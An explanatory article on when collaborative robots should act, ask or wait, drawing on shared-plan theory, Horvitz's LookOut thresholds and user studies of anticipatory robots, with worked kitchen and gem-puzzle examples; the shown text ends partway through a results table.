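# Acting before the command: how robots that follow a predicted joint plan affect efficiency and trust

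## What it means for a robot to act on a predicted joint plan

Human–robot collaboration is the study of robots and people who work on the same task in the same place. One recurring problem is when the robot should act. It can wait for a person's command, or it can estimate what the two of them are trying to do and start its part early.

A person wants to make an omelette. She has put butter and a bowl on the counter and is scrubbing a frying pan at the sink. She will need eggs from the fridge, which is next to a robot with an arm. The robot can fetch the eggs unasked, ask whether she wants them, or stay where it is until she says something.

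If she did want the eggs and the robot fetches them while she scrubs, the two jobs overlap instead of running one after the other. Suppose the scrubbing takes forty seconds and the fetching fifteen. She avoids the fifteen-second wait she would have had if the robot had waited for her to finish scrubbing and ask. She also doesn't have to give an order, which saves a little effort each time and adds up over a meal with thirty such steps.

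Fetching the eggs before she asks can also go wrong. She may be frying a cheese sandwich, and somebody then has to put the eggs back. She may have already taken eggs out, so the robot has duplicated her work, or she may turn to the fridge at the same moment and the two get in each other's way. She may also have wanted to do everything herself because she likes cooking, and then a better guess about the eggs would not have helped.

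A *command* is an explicit instruction or request for the robot to act. A *reactive robot* acts only after a command or after the human's step is complete, while an *anticipatory robot* acts on a prediction before any command. In *Anticipation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hoffman (2010) distinguished a reactive agent, which decides using only the current state, from an anticipatory agent, which also uses a probabilistic view of what its teammate will do. A robot that brings the salt after seeing beaten eggs in the bowl is therefore reactive, even though nobody gave it a command.

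The prediction usually comes from *goal inference*, which means estimating how probable each possible goal is from a person's actions, gaze or words. In the kitchen, the estimate might be 0.8 for an omelette, 0.15 for pancakes and 0.05 for the sandwich. Pancakes also need eggs, so the probability that the person wants eggs is 0.95, and the robot can be more certain of the next useful step than of the goal. A *joint plan* assigns steps to both the human and the robot to reach one shared goal. The robot can know the goal without knowing who will fetch and who will cook, and some systems infer that too.

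### "Anticipatory" and "proactive"

Many researchers call such robots proactive, but they disagree on what the word means. Zargham (2026), in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, describes the concept as loosely defined and inconsistently applied. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) lists some of what roboticists have meant by "proactivity" and "anticipation": choosing the exact moment of an action, starting a conversation, volunteering information, asking questions, and meeting a need before the person voices it. *The Individual-Targeting Assumption* (2026), a review of robots in groups of people, uses a similarly broad definition that covers any robot that offers help without waiting for an explicit command.

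Others use "proactive" in a narrower sense that conflicts with this one. In *Anticipation and Proactivity*, Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu call a robot anticipatory when it predicts the person's next actions, accepts them and gets ready. They call it proactive when it predicts those actions but does not accept them, and prompts the person to do something better. By these definitions, the robot that brings the eggs is anticipatory, while a robot that points out that the eggs are a month old and suggests soup is proactive. *Visual Proactivity* (2026) also treats proactivity as guiding the person, but there the robot can do this by movement alone. For example, someone about to hand over an object at one spot sees the robot heading for another and changes course.

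A robot that follows a person's plan affects her control over the task differently from one that tries to change it. From here on, *anticipatory* describes systems that act on a prediction before a command, including many that their builders call proactive.

### Where joint plans come from

The idea of a plan shared by two partners comes from the philosophy of action and from early AI research on conversation. In 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman analysed what he called shared cooperative activity. The robotics paper *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2007) summarised his requirements as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to supporting each other.

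Bratman's later book, *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), restates his account of shared intention in five parts. Each partner intends that they do the thing together, that this come about partly through the other's intention, and that their sub-plans mesh and they respond to one another along the way. Each one's intention persists, other things equal, only if the other's does, and all of this is largely out in the open between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates meshing with two people who agree on the goal of painting the house but do not share an intention, because one intends to paint it green all over and the other purple.

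Bratman also stresses that plans are typically partial. People decide to take a trip and leave the ride from the airport for later. Anticipatory robots act on these undecided details, as when the cook has decided to make an omelette but not who will get the eggs. On his account, a partner who knows that the other needs help, for example with luggage, has reason to give it, which favours fetching the eggs. But a partner also has reason to avoid anything incompatible with the other playing her role, which counts against fetching them if the cook regards that as her job.

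In AI, Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner needed a similar idea to explain dialogue. Earlier programs were built on the assumption that one agent made the plan and the other only inferred it and carried it out. In *Plans for Discourse*, Grosz and Sidner (1988) called this the "master-slave assumption" and rejected it. In their example, two children, one with blue blocks and one with green, build a tower together. The children have a SharedPlan for the whole tower, rather than one plan for a blue tower with gaps and another for a green tower with gaps. Their SharedPlan requires them to intend their actions and to hold mutual beliefs about which actions will produce the tower, who can do each one and who intends to. If one partner wants such a plan, the other still has to assent, explicitly or implicitly, before it exists.

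*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) extended the theory and illustrated it with a cooking example. Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. They have to agree at least partly on a recipe for the joint work, and each has to intend that the other succeed. Neither needs the full details of the other's dish, but they cannot both use the same pan at the same time.

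Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque asked what holds a team together when something goes wrong. Their paper *Teamwork* (1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate without being a team. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) formalizes a team's commitment as a *joint persistent goal*. Two partners have one when they mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved and that they both want it. The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for it has gone. A partner who privately finds out that the goal is achieved or impossible may stop pursuing it, but must then aim to make this known to the other.

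Levesque and colleagues directed this last clause at Grosz and Sidner, among others. Suppose driver A is leading driver B home, and each merely intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he does not know the way, he could speed off and leave B puzzled on the road without violating that arrangement. In the kitchen, the clause means that a robot that opens the fridge and finds no eggs has to tell the cook before it goes back to its corner.

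All of these accounts require something mutual, but a prediction is one-sided. The robot's 0.8 is its own estimate, and the cook may not know that it has one. Researchers call it *keyhole recognition* when an observer infers the plan of someone who is unaware of the observer, and most philosophers would hesitate to call the result a shared plan. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert would refuse to, because in her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, shared activity starts only when each party openly expresses readiness for it. Bratman's account is more permissive, because the intentions he describes can be tacit. Grosz and Sidner also allow implicit assent, as when the cook sees the robot turn towards the fridge and goes on scrubbing. An anticipatory robot therefore treats a plan as joint because the person will probably accept it, and any acceptance comes after the robot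 has started to move.

### Preparing, doing its own share, taking over

The effect of acting on a prediction depends on what the robot does early. The mildest option is a *preparatory action*, in which the robot rolls up to the fridge or stretches an arm towards the handle and stops there. This is easy to reverse. Hoffman describes a robot, Shimon, that improvises on the marimba with human musicians. Its arms need time to travel along the instrument, so it moves them into position early and strikes only when the note is due. If it guesses wrong, a mallet is over the wrong bar but hasn't made a sound.

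Preparation can still influence people. If a robot's movement alone can make someone change course in a handover, a robot waiting at the fridge may nudge the cook towards eggs before she has decided on them. It also shows her what the robot expects to do next, so she has a chance to say no.

The robot can go further and carry out its own share of the plan, such as fetching the eggs or, if that is its job, cracking them. Cracking them is much riskier, because eggs on the counter can go back in the fridge, while cracking is a *committing action*, one that changes the task or the world and is hard to undo. The chance of being wrong can also grow as the robot gets further into the plan. With the estimates above, bringing eggs is a mistake one time in twenty, while beating them with salt and pepper for an omelette is a mistake one time in five. The harder an action is to undo, the surer the robot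 should be before it acts instead of asking or waiting.

Taking over the human's share can also go wrong when the robot's prediction is right. For example, the cook may be annoyed when the robot makes the omelette she wanted. In *Smart Help*, Cao (2024) warns that a household helper can cause discomfort if it correctly infers the user's goals and then simply does the work. Cao's alternative helper also estimates which goals the person could complete alone.

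In *Structuring User Preferences for Task Delegation and Proactivity in Assistive Meal Preparation*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked twenty people in Taiwan to vote on thirteen types of kitchen action. Each person had a fixed budget of credits, and cast positive votes for jobs they wanted a robot to support and negative votes for jobs they preferred to do themselves. Each additional vote on the same action used more credits than the last, so participants had to prioritize. Cleaning scored highest in every group, with averages between 5.4 and 6.8. Tasting, smelling and touching the food scored between −1.5 and −3.0. Beginners were glad to hand over cutting and similar work, but more experienced cooks were much less willing.

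Pan and colleagues also asked participants to choose between a robot that waits for a command, one that proposes an action and waits for approval, and one that acts at once. Most chose the robot that proposes as their default, saying that a spoken check takes little effort and that they worried about unexpected behaviour. They were more willing to let the robot act at once when the task was routine and would not interfere with their workspace. The participants judged written descriptions with no robot present, so the survey measures what people expect to like. Their preferences might change after a week of answering a robot's questions.

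### Measuring speed, fluency and trust

*Efficiency* is the simplest of the three to measure, since it is mostly the time the team needs to finish the task. *Fluency* is how well the human and robot time their actions together. In 2007 Hoffman and Breazeal found no generally accepted measures of fluency, even for human teams, and proposed three. *Concurrent motion* is the share of the time in which both partners are moving. *Human idle time* is the share in which the person is waiting. *Functional delay* is the time between the end of the person's action and the robot's action that follows from it. Researchers also ask people how fluent the work felt. *Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on the robot, which researchers measure by questionnaire or by counting how often the person steps in.

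Acting on a prediction can make collaboration more fluent without significantly shortening the task. In Hoffman and Breazeal's experiment with a simulated robot, both partners were moving 32 percent of the time when the robot was anticipatory and 23 percent when it was reactive. The anticipatory robot also reduced functional delay, and people rated its contribution to fluency higher. But human idle time did not change, and neither average time per task nor trust differed significantly.

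Part of the explanation is that the cook needs forty seconds for the pan whatever the robot does, so the omelette is ready at the same time whether the eggs arrive after twenty seconds or forty. A robot that brings them early looks more helpful but saves no extra time, and it has less time to watch her before committing itself. Concurrent motion is especially easy to score well on because it also counts useless movement, so even a robot that kept carrying the wrong things across the room would get a high score.

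A reactive robot is slow but seldom wrong, which can earn people's trust. One participant in the 2007 study praised it because it "did not mess up". Both groups' average trust ratings were between 6 and 7 on a seven-point scale, which left the anticipatory robot little room to score higher.

Fluency and speed can also improve together. Hoffman reports a later experiment in which a robotic desk lamp had to shine the right colour on the right spot, in a sequence of eight actions repeated ten times. Once it had learned the sequence, the anticipatory version of the lamp needed less evidence from its sensors before it moved. Total task time and human idle time fell, and people felt the interaction was more fluent. The lamp occasionally started a wrong movement and corrected itself, but these mistakes did almost no harm in this task.

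The evidence on trust is more limited. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu had 24 volunteers carry an object towards a robot, past obstacles that left at least four routes. The reactive version of the robot steered towards the volunteer's hand, and the anticipatory version steered towards where a model predicted the hand would be 2.5 seconds later. A third version also asked volunteers which route they preferred when they chose a needlessly long one. Volunteers rated the anticipatory robot above the reactive one for fluency and comfort. They found the version that asked questions less smooth, because asking interrupts the work, but overall they liked it about as much as the anticipatory one.

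Trust ratings also differed between the three versions, but the effect was slightly too small for a study of this size to detect reliably. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu were cautious and did not count it, which leaves open whether the versions affect trust. The volunteers never handed the object over, so a wrong prediction had little consequence for them. Trust may well differ when a mistake can break something, such as an egg.

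## The LookOut assistant and the choice between acting, asking and waiting

How sure a robot should be before it acts depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how much a right one would help. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) showed how to calculate this for office software. His example was LookOut, an assistant he and colleagues at Microsoft Research built for the Outlook email and calendar program.

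When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to check her calendar or schedule a meeting. If the probability was high, it looked for a date and time in the text, opened her calendar and filled in an appointment, which she could correct, save or close. If the probability was in a middle range, it asked whether she wanted help. If the probability was low, it did nothing, but she could still start it by clicking an icon.

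The probability came from a text classifier that Horvitz trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. LookOut kept learning from its user by storing a message as another relevant example whenever she opened her calendar soon after reading it.

In the lecture slides *AI as Design Material*, Mutlu notes that LookOut never became a product but finds the same pattern in later software. Google Maps, for instance, reroutes a driver around a closed road without asking, but when another route would save five minutes, it only suggests the change. The rule can also apply to robots, since it requires a probability and a value for each outcome, and a robot can have both.

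### The threshold probability

Horvitz starts with four outcomes. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the program either acts or waits. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that she has the goal, the expected utilities are:

EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

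The *threshold probability*, p*, is the value of p at which the two are equal. Let L be the loss from acting on a wrong guess instead of waiting, u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Let B be the benefit of acting on a right guess instead of waiting, u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal). If both are positive, solving for p gives:

p* = L / (L + B)

Above p*, acting is better on average, and below it waiting is.

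Take the robot by the fridge again, and suppose the outcomes have these invented values:

| | The cook wants eggs | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fetches them | 1 | 0 |
| Robot waits | 0.4 | 1 |
| Robot asks | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Waiting is worth 0.4 when she wants eggs because she still gets them, but later and after giving an order. If the robot can't ask, L is 1 and B is 0.6, so it should fetch the eggs when p is above 1/1.6, or 0.625.

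Horvitz then adds asking as a third option, with one utility for when the user has the goal and another for when she doesn't. Asking is usually worse than acting when she has the goal, because she has to answer first, and better when she doesn't. With the values in the table, fetching is worth p, waiting is worth 1 − 0.6p and asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1p. Waiting and asking are equally good when p is 0.3/0.7, about 0.43, and asking and fetching are equally good when p is 0.7/0.9, about 0.78. The robot should therefore wait below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and fetch above 0.78. When p is 0.7, for example, asking is worth 0.77, fetching 0.70 and waiting 0.58.

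If the robot can ask, it does so between 0.43 and 0.78. This makes it more forward below 0.625, where it would otherwise have kept quiet, and less forward above 0.625, where it would otherwise have acted.

### How the limits move

The upper limit rises when a mistake does more harm. Suppose the robot is about to beat the eggs with salt and pepper, and doing this when she doesn't want it has a utility of −1 instead of 0. Horvitz puts utilities between 0 and 1, but rescaling them all doesn't change the thresholds. The robot should now act only above 0.89, while the lower limit stays at 0.43. The earlier estimate for an omelette was 0.8, so the robot should ask before it seasons anything. It can still fetch the eggs without asking, because the probability that she needs them is 0.95.

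A more annoying question narrows the range in which the robot should ask. If both values for asking fall by 0.1, the robot should ask only between 0.57 and 0.67. If they fall by more than about 0.14, asking is never the best option, and the robot returns to the single threshold of 0.625.

Time pressure, by contrast, lowers the probability at which the robot should stop waiting. For a cook in a hurry, waiting when she wants eggs might be worth 0.1 instead of 0.4. The robot should then start asking when the probability that she wants eggs reaches 0.3. If it can't ask, it should act when that probability is above 0.53.

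For a cook who would rather fetch her own ingredients, B is negative, so no probability is high enough to justify acting.

Horvitz also recommends "doing less" when the program is uncertain, as long as it does the smaller task correctly. If LookOut couldn't find a definite date in the email, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week. For a robot, doing less often means taking a preparatory action, such as rolling to the fridge and stopping there. If that is worth 0.7 when the cook wants eggs and 0.9 when she doesn't, it beats the three options in the table whenever the probability that she wants eggs is between 0.25 and 0.67. This covers much of the range where the robot would otherwise have asked. The robot can also ask while it rolls.

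### When LookOut interrupted

LookOut had to time its offers of help, because an early offer distracts a user who is still reading and a late one saves her little. Horvitz and his colleagues recorded how long several people spent on a message before they started LookOut by hand. People took longer over longer messages, but the relationship was roughly S-shaped, with the delay levelling off for long messages. LookOut used a default version of this curve to set how long it would wait before offering help. It could also fit a curve to its own user, or she could set a fixed delay.

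LookOut also needed a limit on how long to wait for an answer to a question. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud and listened for a reply such as "sure" or "go away". If none came, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the estimated probability that the user wanted help was higher, or when it heard the user say "hmmm".

The user's attention also affects the utilities in the rule. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is concentrating on other work, because an unwanted calendar window then does more harm, and lower on a large screen, where it does less. A kitchen robot should wait to ask its question while the cook is draining boiling pasta. But it can't wait for a good moment as freely as LookOut can, because bringing the eggs saves her time only if the robot does it before she finishes the pan.

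### What a question costs a robot

LookOut made a separate decision about each email. A robot working beside someone can speak at any moment, and a second question two seconds after the first is more annoying than one a minute later. Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, built this into a planner called CommPlan. Its cost for a message depends on t, the time since the robot last spoke:

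cost = a × b^(1 − t/h), for t up to h, and a after that

Here a is the minimum cost, b sets how much higher the cost is just after a message, and h is how long the cost stays above the minimum. They set a to 1, b to 15 and h to three seconds. A message therefore costs 15 immediately after the last one, about 6 after one second, about 2.5 after two, and 1 from three seconds on.

Every 0.3 seconds, CommPlan chooses among movements and messages together by looking ahead at how each would affect the rest of the task. A question is worth asking if the likely answers would save enough time or prevent enough collisions, so the benefit of asking varies, unlike the fixed 0.8 in the kitchen example. Looking ahead requires a model of the person. Unhelkar and colleagues learned part of this model from three people who did the task without talking, and filled in the rest by hand. They assumed, for example,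 that a person answers a question 90 percent of the time.

The researchers tested CommPlan with 15 people, who made sandwiches while a robot arm poured juice. Each person and the robot had to prepare four meals as fast as possible and could not work at the same spot at the same time. The robot could say what it was about to do, ask where the person was going, or tell them where to make the next sandwich. Each participant worked with a silent robot, a robot with hand-written rules for speaking, and a robot using CommPlan. All three robots used the same predictions of where the person would go next.

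| | Team score | Time (seconds) | Messages from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312 | 98.7 | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 | 5.4 |

The score penalised time and collisions, so scores closer to zero are better. CommPlan scored significantly better than both the silent robot and the robot with hand-written rules. The robot with hand-written rules asked when no destination had a probability above 0.35, and announced each activity it chose. It did no better than the silent robot, although it spoke almost as often as CommPlan. The content and timing of the robot's messages seem to have mattered more than how much it spoke.

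The evidence on speed and people's opinions is weaker. CommPlan's seven-second advantage over the silent robot could be due to chance, and participants' ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly. The team score also didn't account for the burden of the messages, so it can't show whether participants found them worth listening to.

Asking questions seems to help robots infer a person's goal. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) simulated 967 cooking sessions in which a robot had to work out the recipe. Without questions, the robot made 4.9 unhelpful moves per session, and its last wrong guess about the recipe came about 60 percent of the way through. When it could ask, it asked about two questions per session and made 4.1 or 3.1 unhelpful moves, depending on the language model. Its last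 wrong guess came within the first 7 percent of the session.

Their robot asks whenever its uncertainty about the goal, measured as entropy, exceeds a penalty for interrupting that falls with time since the last question. This rule leaves out how harmful a mistake would be, and it can produce unnecessary questions. With the earlier estimates for the omelette, the pancakes and the sandwich, the entropy is 56 percent of the maximum for three goals, so the robot would ask if the penalty were below that level. Under Horvitz's rule, it would fetch the eggs without asking, because she almost certainly needs them.

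### When the person can say it first

A person can also tell the robot what she wants before it asks. Domínguez-Vidal, Rodríguez and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Perception–Intention–Action Cycle in Human–Robot Collaborative Tasks*, tested this in Barcelona with 58 volunteers. Each volunteer carried an 80-centimetre steel bar around walls with a wheeled robot. The handle at the volunteer's end had buttons for stating an intention.

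In the first round, 27 people met a no-entry sign that the robot couldn't read. Without the buttons, they had to push the robot back until it chose another route. With the buttons, they could reject the route or take control. The average force they used fell from 8.6 to 5.7 newtons, and their trust in the robot rose from 4.0 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Everyone did the run without buttons before the run with them, so practice may explain part of the change. Trust was higher, at 5.6, in an earlier run where the robot only followed the person, but that run had no sign.

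The second round compared stated intention with inferred intention. Thirteen other volunteers supplied extra training data for a neural network that predicted how the person would push during the next second. The network was more than 92 percent accurate. Another 18 volunteers then did the task four times: with the predictor alone, with buttons alone (left, middle and right), with both aids, and with neither.

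The volunteers split about evenly when choosing between the predictor and the buttons, though more found the buttons safer and more found the predictor smoother. When they could also choose the combination, over three quarters picked it as the most suitable for the task. They trusted the combined system more than the predictor alone, but not significantly more than the buttons alone. One volunteer liked having a robot that predicted intentions but added that "it can be wrong". Another wanted a robot that needed no instructions at all.

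Neither aid made the task significantly faster. Runs averaged 58 seconds with neither aid, 61 with the predictor, 73 with the buttons and 67 with both, and the times varied a lot because people chose different routes. Practice confounds this comparison too, because the run with neither aid always came first and the combined run always came last. Domínguez-Vidal and colleagues also cite the small number of volunteers and the laboratory setting as limitations.

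In Horvitz's terms, the buttons give the robot information without an interruption. They also make its mistakes less harmful, because the person can correct them early. If easy correction raised the value of wrongly fetching eggs from 0 to 0.3, the kitchen robot could act when the probability that the person wants eggs is above 0.67, instead of 0.78. A robot can therefore be justified in taking more initiative when a person can stop it.

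### Learning when to ask

A robot that stays with someone for days can use the answer to one question on later days. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, May 2026) studied this in simulated homes with ten simulated humans, each with a personality profile and a daily routine. Each day had twelve hourly steps, and a run lasted five days with the same person or nine days with three people in turn. At each step the robot saw the person begin a task, guessed their overall intention, and then guessed which help they needed. It could ask the person at either point, up to a daily limit on questions.

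The main version learned when to ask by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn more reward. If c is the cost of a question, the rewards for each decision were:

- 1 for not asking when the robot's guess was good enough
- 1 − c for asking when it needed to
- −c for asking when it didn't need to
- −1 for not asking when its guess was wrong

These are utilities of the kind Horvitz used. If p is the probability that the guess is good enough and c is the penalty for asking a question, going ahead is worth 2p − 1 and asking is worth 1 − p − c. For a single decision, the robot should go ahead when p is above (2 − c)/3, which is 0.6 if c is 0.2. A second version sets its threshold more directly, asking when its estimated probability that it should ask is above the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for an error. If an error is five times as bad as a question,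 that threshold is 0.2. Unlike LookOut, neither version can choose to wait.

He and colleagues measure the result with what they call *Clarification Utility*, the number of steps with correct help divided by the number of steps plus the number of questions. A robot that helps correctly in 8 of 12 steps without asking scores 8/12, or 0.67. If it asks three questions and helps correctly in 11 steps as a result, it scores 11/15, or 0.73. If it asks at every step and always helps correctly, it scores only 12/24, or 0.5.

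The measure becomes stricter about questions as the robot improves. At a score of 0.73, one more question raises the score only if it has a better than 73 percent chance of correcting a wrong step. The measure also penalizes every question equally, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and treats all mistakes alike, so putting a cup in the wrong place lowers the score as much as throwing away dinner.

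The versions that could ask questions generally inferred both the intention and the task better than those that could not, though asking more did not reliably help. A version that learned from two examples in its prompt asked the most and was often accurate, but the two versions described above were nearly as accurate with fewer questions. Those two often asked a lot at first and less later, once they had a history to rely on.

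All of these people were simulated. They answered every question truthfully, so each answer replaced the robot's guess with the correct information, and they never got tired of being asked. Earlier tests found that the simulated routines resembled those of real people, which makes the guessing task more realistic but doesn't show how real people would feel about being asked several questions a day.

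PACT's early questions also suggest that the evidence behind a probability matters, which Horvitz's rule leaves out. For a single decision, it makes no difference whether a probability of 0.7 comes from months with this cook or from what other cooks usually do. Over many meals it does, because the robot learns much more from a new cook's answer. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that an assistant should therefore respond differently to the same probability depending on the evidence behind it. Their example is a home assistant that adjusts the lights itself when it has often seen the user do so in the same situation, but only suggests it the first time.

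An and colleagues also warn against treating all uncertainty as missing data. Someone who has eggs on about half of all mornings may have no fixed preference to discover. The robot can ask what she wants today, but asking more about what she usually wants won't help. They propose this as a direction for research and haven't tested it with users.

### Where the utilities come from

The rule gives exact thresholds, but they are only as reliable as the utilities used to calculate them. Users could change LookOut's default utilities or set the thresholds for asking and acting directly, which many people would find easier than explaining the utilities behind them. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold directly still involves an implicit judgement about utilities. For example, by the formula for p*, someone who allows only acting or waiting and sets the threshold at 0.9 is treating a wrong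 action as nine times as bad as a right one is good.

Robot builders mostly choose the values themselves. Unhelkar and colleagues set the penalty for speaking by weighing it against the penalties for delay and collision, and used the same values for all participants. They found this harder as the robot gained more things to say, and called the penalty for communication an under-explored problem. In a factory, a designer can compute some penalties from how long each task takes. There is no such measure for the annoyance of a question, yet in the kitchen example, changing its penalty by 0.14 eliminates asking altogether.

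### Whether the probabilities are right

A probability is *calibrated* if it matches how often the robot is right. When the robot estimates 0.8, the person should have the goal about 80 percent of the time. Suppose the kitchen robot estimates 0.8 when the true figure is 0.6. It fetches the eggs, which is worth 0.60 on average. Waiting would have been worth 0.64 and asking 0.76, so overconfidence leads it to choose the worst of the three options.

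LookOut's training data could have caused this kind of error. Half of the training emails were relevant to the calendar, but the share in a real inbox may be much lower. If it is one in ten, and nothing corrects for the difference, an estimate of 0.8 corresponds to a true probability of about 0.31. The messages LookOut collected from its user would have reduced this error over time. Horvitz did not report testing how well its probabilities matched what users wanted.

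Calibration is still a problem for the neural networks that newer robots use. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) notes that these networks are often overconfident, but that simply rescaling their outputs can correct much of this. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) tested models that interpret images and text together. One of them, Qwen, was consistently more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. For another, InternVL, this depended on the type of input. Even Qwen's result doesn't establish calibration. A model could show the same pattern with 0.99 confidence when right and 0.95 when wrong, and a robot using the kitchen thresholds would then act every time.

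Some researchers avoid relying on the raw probabilities. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, say 10 percent, and the method uses past examples with known answers to work out how many options the robot must keep so that the right one is included at least 90 percent of the time. If one option remains, the robot can act, and if several do, it can ask the person to choose. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead adjusts the threshold for requesting help by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed, because one doubtful step can affect every later step.

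With conformal prediction, the user chooses an error rate instead of utilities. This is simpler, but it counts a misplaced cup and a ruined dinner as the same error. The guarantee on the error rate holds only on average, and only if new situations resemble the past examples. It may therefore fail when a robot starts working with a new cook, because the robot has little data about her.

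## Inferring a joint plan from actions and instructions

Horvitz's rule needs a probability for each goal but doesn't supply one. LookOut inferred these probabilities from only the words of an email. A robot working next to someone can also watch her move, and where she was heading when she made an ambiguous request may clarify what she meant.

In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) combined evidence from actions and instructions in one model. They assume that the person has a joint plan for what she and the robot will each do, acts on her own part, and sometimes says some of the robot's part aloud. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) develops the model into an assistant called CLIPS, which also decides how to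 help.

Both groups used a puzzle called Doors, Keys and Gems. A person and a robot move around a grid, and the person wants one of four gems, but the robot doesn't know which. Some of the gems are behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys, hand them over and unlock doors, but only the person can pick up a gem.

### From goals to probabilities

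The inference starts with a *prior*, the probability of each goal before the robot has seen or heard anything. With four gems and no other information, each gem has a prior of 0.25.

For each gem, a planning program then works out a joint plan, an efficient way for the two of them to get it together. The plan predicts the person's moves, though not with certainty, because people don't always take the best route. The probability of a move is proportional to

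exp(−β × cost)

where the cost is what the pair would spend in total to reach the gem if they began with that move, and β is how reliably the person picks the cheapest option. Suppose a step towards the gem makes the total 6 and a step away makes it 8. If β is 0.7, she steps towards the gem with a probability of about 0.8. If β is 0, she is equally likely to go either way.

CLIPS also uses the plan to predict what she might say. It lists the plan's important steps, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and assumes that she mentions up to three of them. A language model then estimates how likely her exact words would be if she wanted to convey those steps. CLIPS doesn't use the language model to guess the goal directly.

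Finally, CLIPS multiplies the three numbers for each gem and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(gem | moves, words) ∝ P(gem) × P(moves | plan) × P(words | plan)

The result is the *posterior*, the probability of each gem given the evidence.

### A puzzle with small numbers

Suppose the person stands in the middle of a corridor. The yellow gem is to her left behind a red door, and the purple gem is to her left behind a blue door. The white gem is to her right behind another red door, and the green gem is to her right in the open. There is a red key near each red door, and one blue key.

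She takes two steps left. Each step has a probability of 0.8 if her gem is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right, so the probability of both steps is 0.64 or 0.04, respectively. Then she says, "Can you pass me the red key?" Suppose those words have a probability of 0.3 if she needs a red key and 0.01 if she doesn't.

| Gem | Start | After two steps left | After the request |
|---|---|---|---|
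| Yellow (left, red door) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Purple (left, blue door) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| White (right, red door) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Green (right, no door) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Her steps alone leave the yellow and purple gems tied, and her words alone would have left the yellow and white gems tied at 0.48 each. Only the two together identify the yellow gem, and therefore the red key on the left.

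The calculation leaves out the robot's own moves because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, they come from the robot's own guesses and so are no evidence of what the person wants. An outside observer can learn from both partners, but a robot that counted its own moves could treat standing still as evidence that she needs no help, and so keep standing still. If it did this during her two steps, and standing still had a probability of 0.9 per turn when she needs no help and 0.1 when she does, the probability of the green gem would rise to 0.71, even though she is walking away from it.

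### Choosing what to do

For each action it could take next, CLIPS works out the cost of reaching each gem, weights the costs by the gems' probabilities and adds them up. It then takes the action with the lowest total, rather than planning only for the most probable gem. The costs below are invented too.

| Robot's action | Yellow | Purple | White | Green | Expected cost after two steps | Expected cost after the request |
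|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch left red key | 6 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| Fetch right red key | 12 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| Fetch blue key | 14 | 6 | 14 | 5 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Wait one turn | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

After two steps the robot should wait, because either key on the left has almost an even chance of being the wrong one. After the request it should fetch the left red key. CLIPS chooses one step at a time, so if the left red key and the blue key lay in the same direction, it would start walking that way before the request. It would take this preparatory action without being explicitly programmed to.

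The same rule can make the robot cautious. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One is on the most efficient route to the gem the person most likely wants, but using up the key there would put the second most likely gem out of reach. CLIPS opens the other door, which leads to both gems. A version that picks a gem at random according to its probability, and then plans for that gem, opens the riskier door 66 percent of the time.

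The rule has a weakness that the table doesn't show: it assumes the robot will know the goal by the next turn, so waiting adds only one turn. In this puzzle, waiting would still be best if finding out the goal took three turns, but a person who stands still reveals nothing, and the robot could keep waiting. The same assumption leaves CLIPS with no way to value asking a question, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name as the next thing to add.

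### With and without an instruction

A robot that acts before a command does without the information in the command. Ying and colleagues measured how much that is. They showed 120 people animations of a person and a robot solving 20 versions of the puzzle. Half of the participants saw the person's instruction at the start, and half saw the same animation without it. At four or five points they ticked every gem that the team might be after. These are the average probabilities for the correct gem:

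| | Before any move | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
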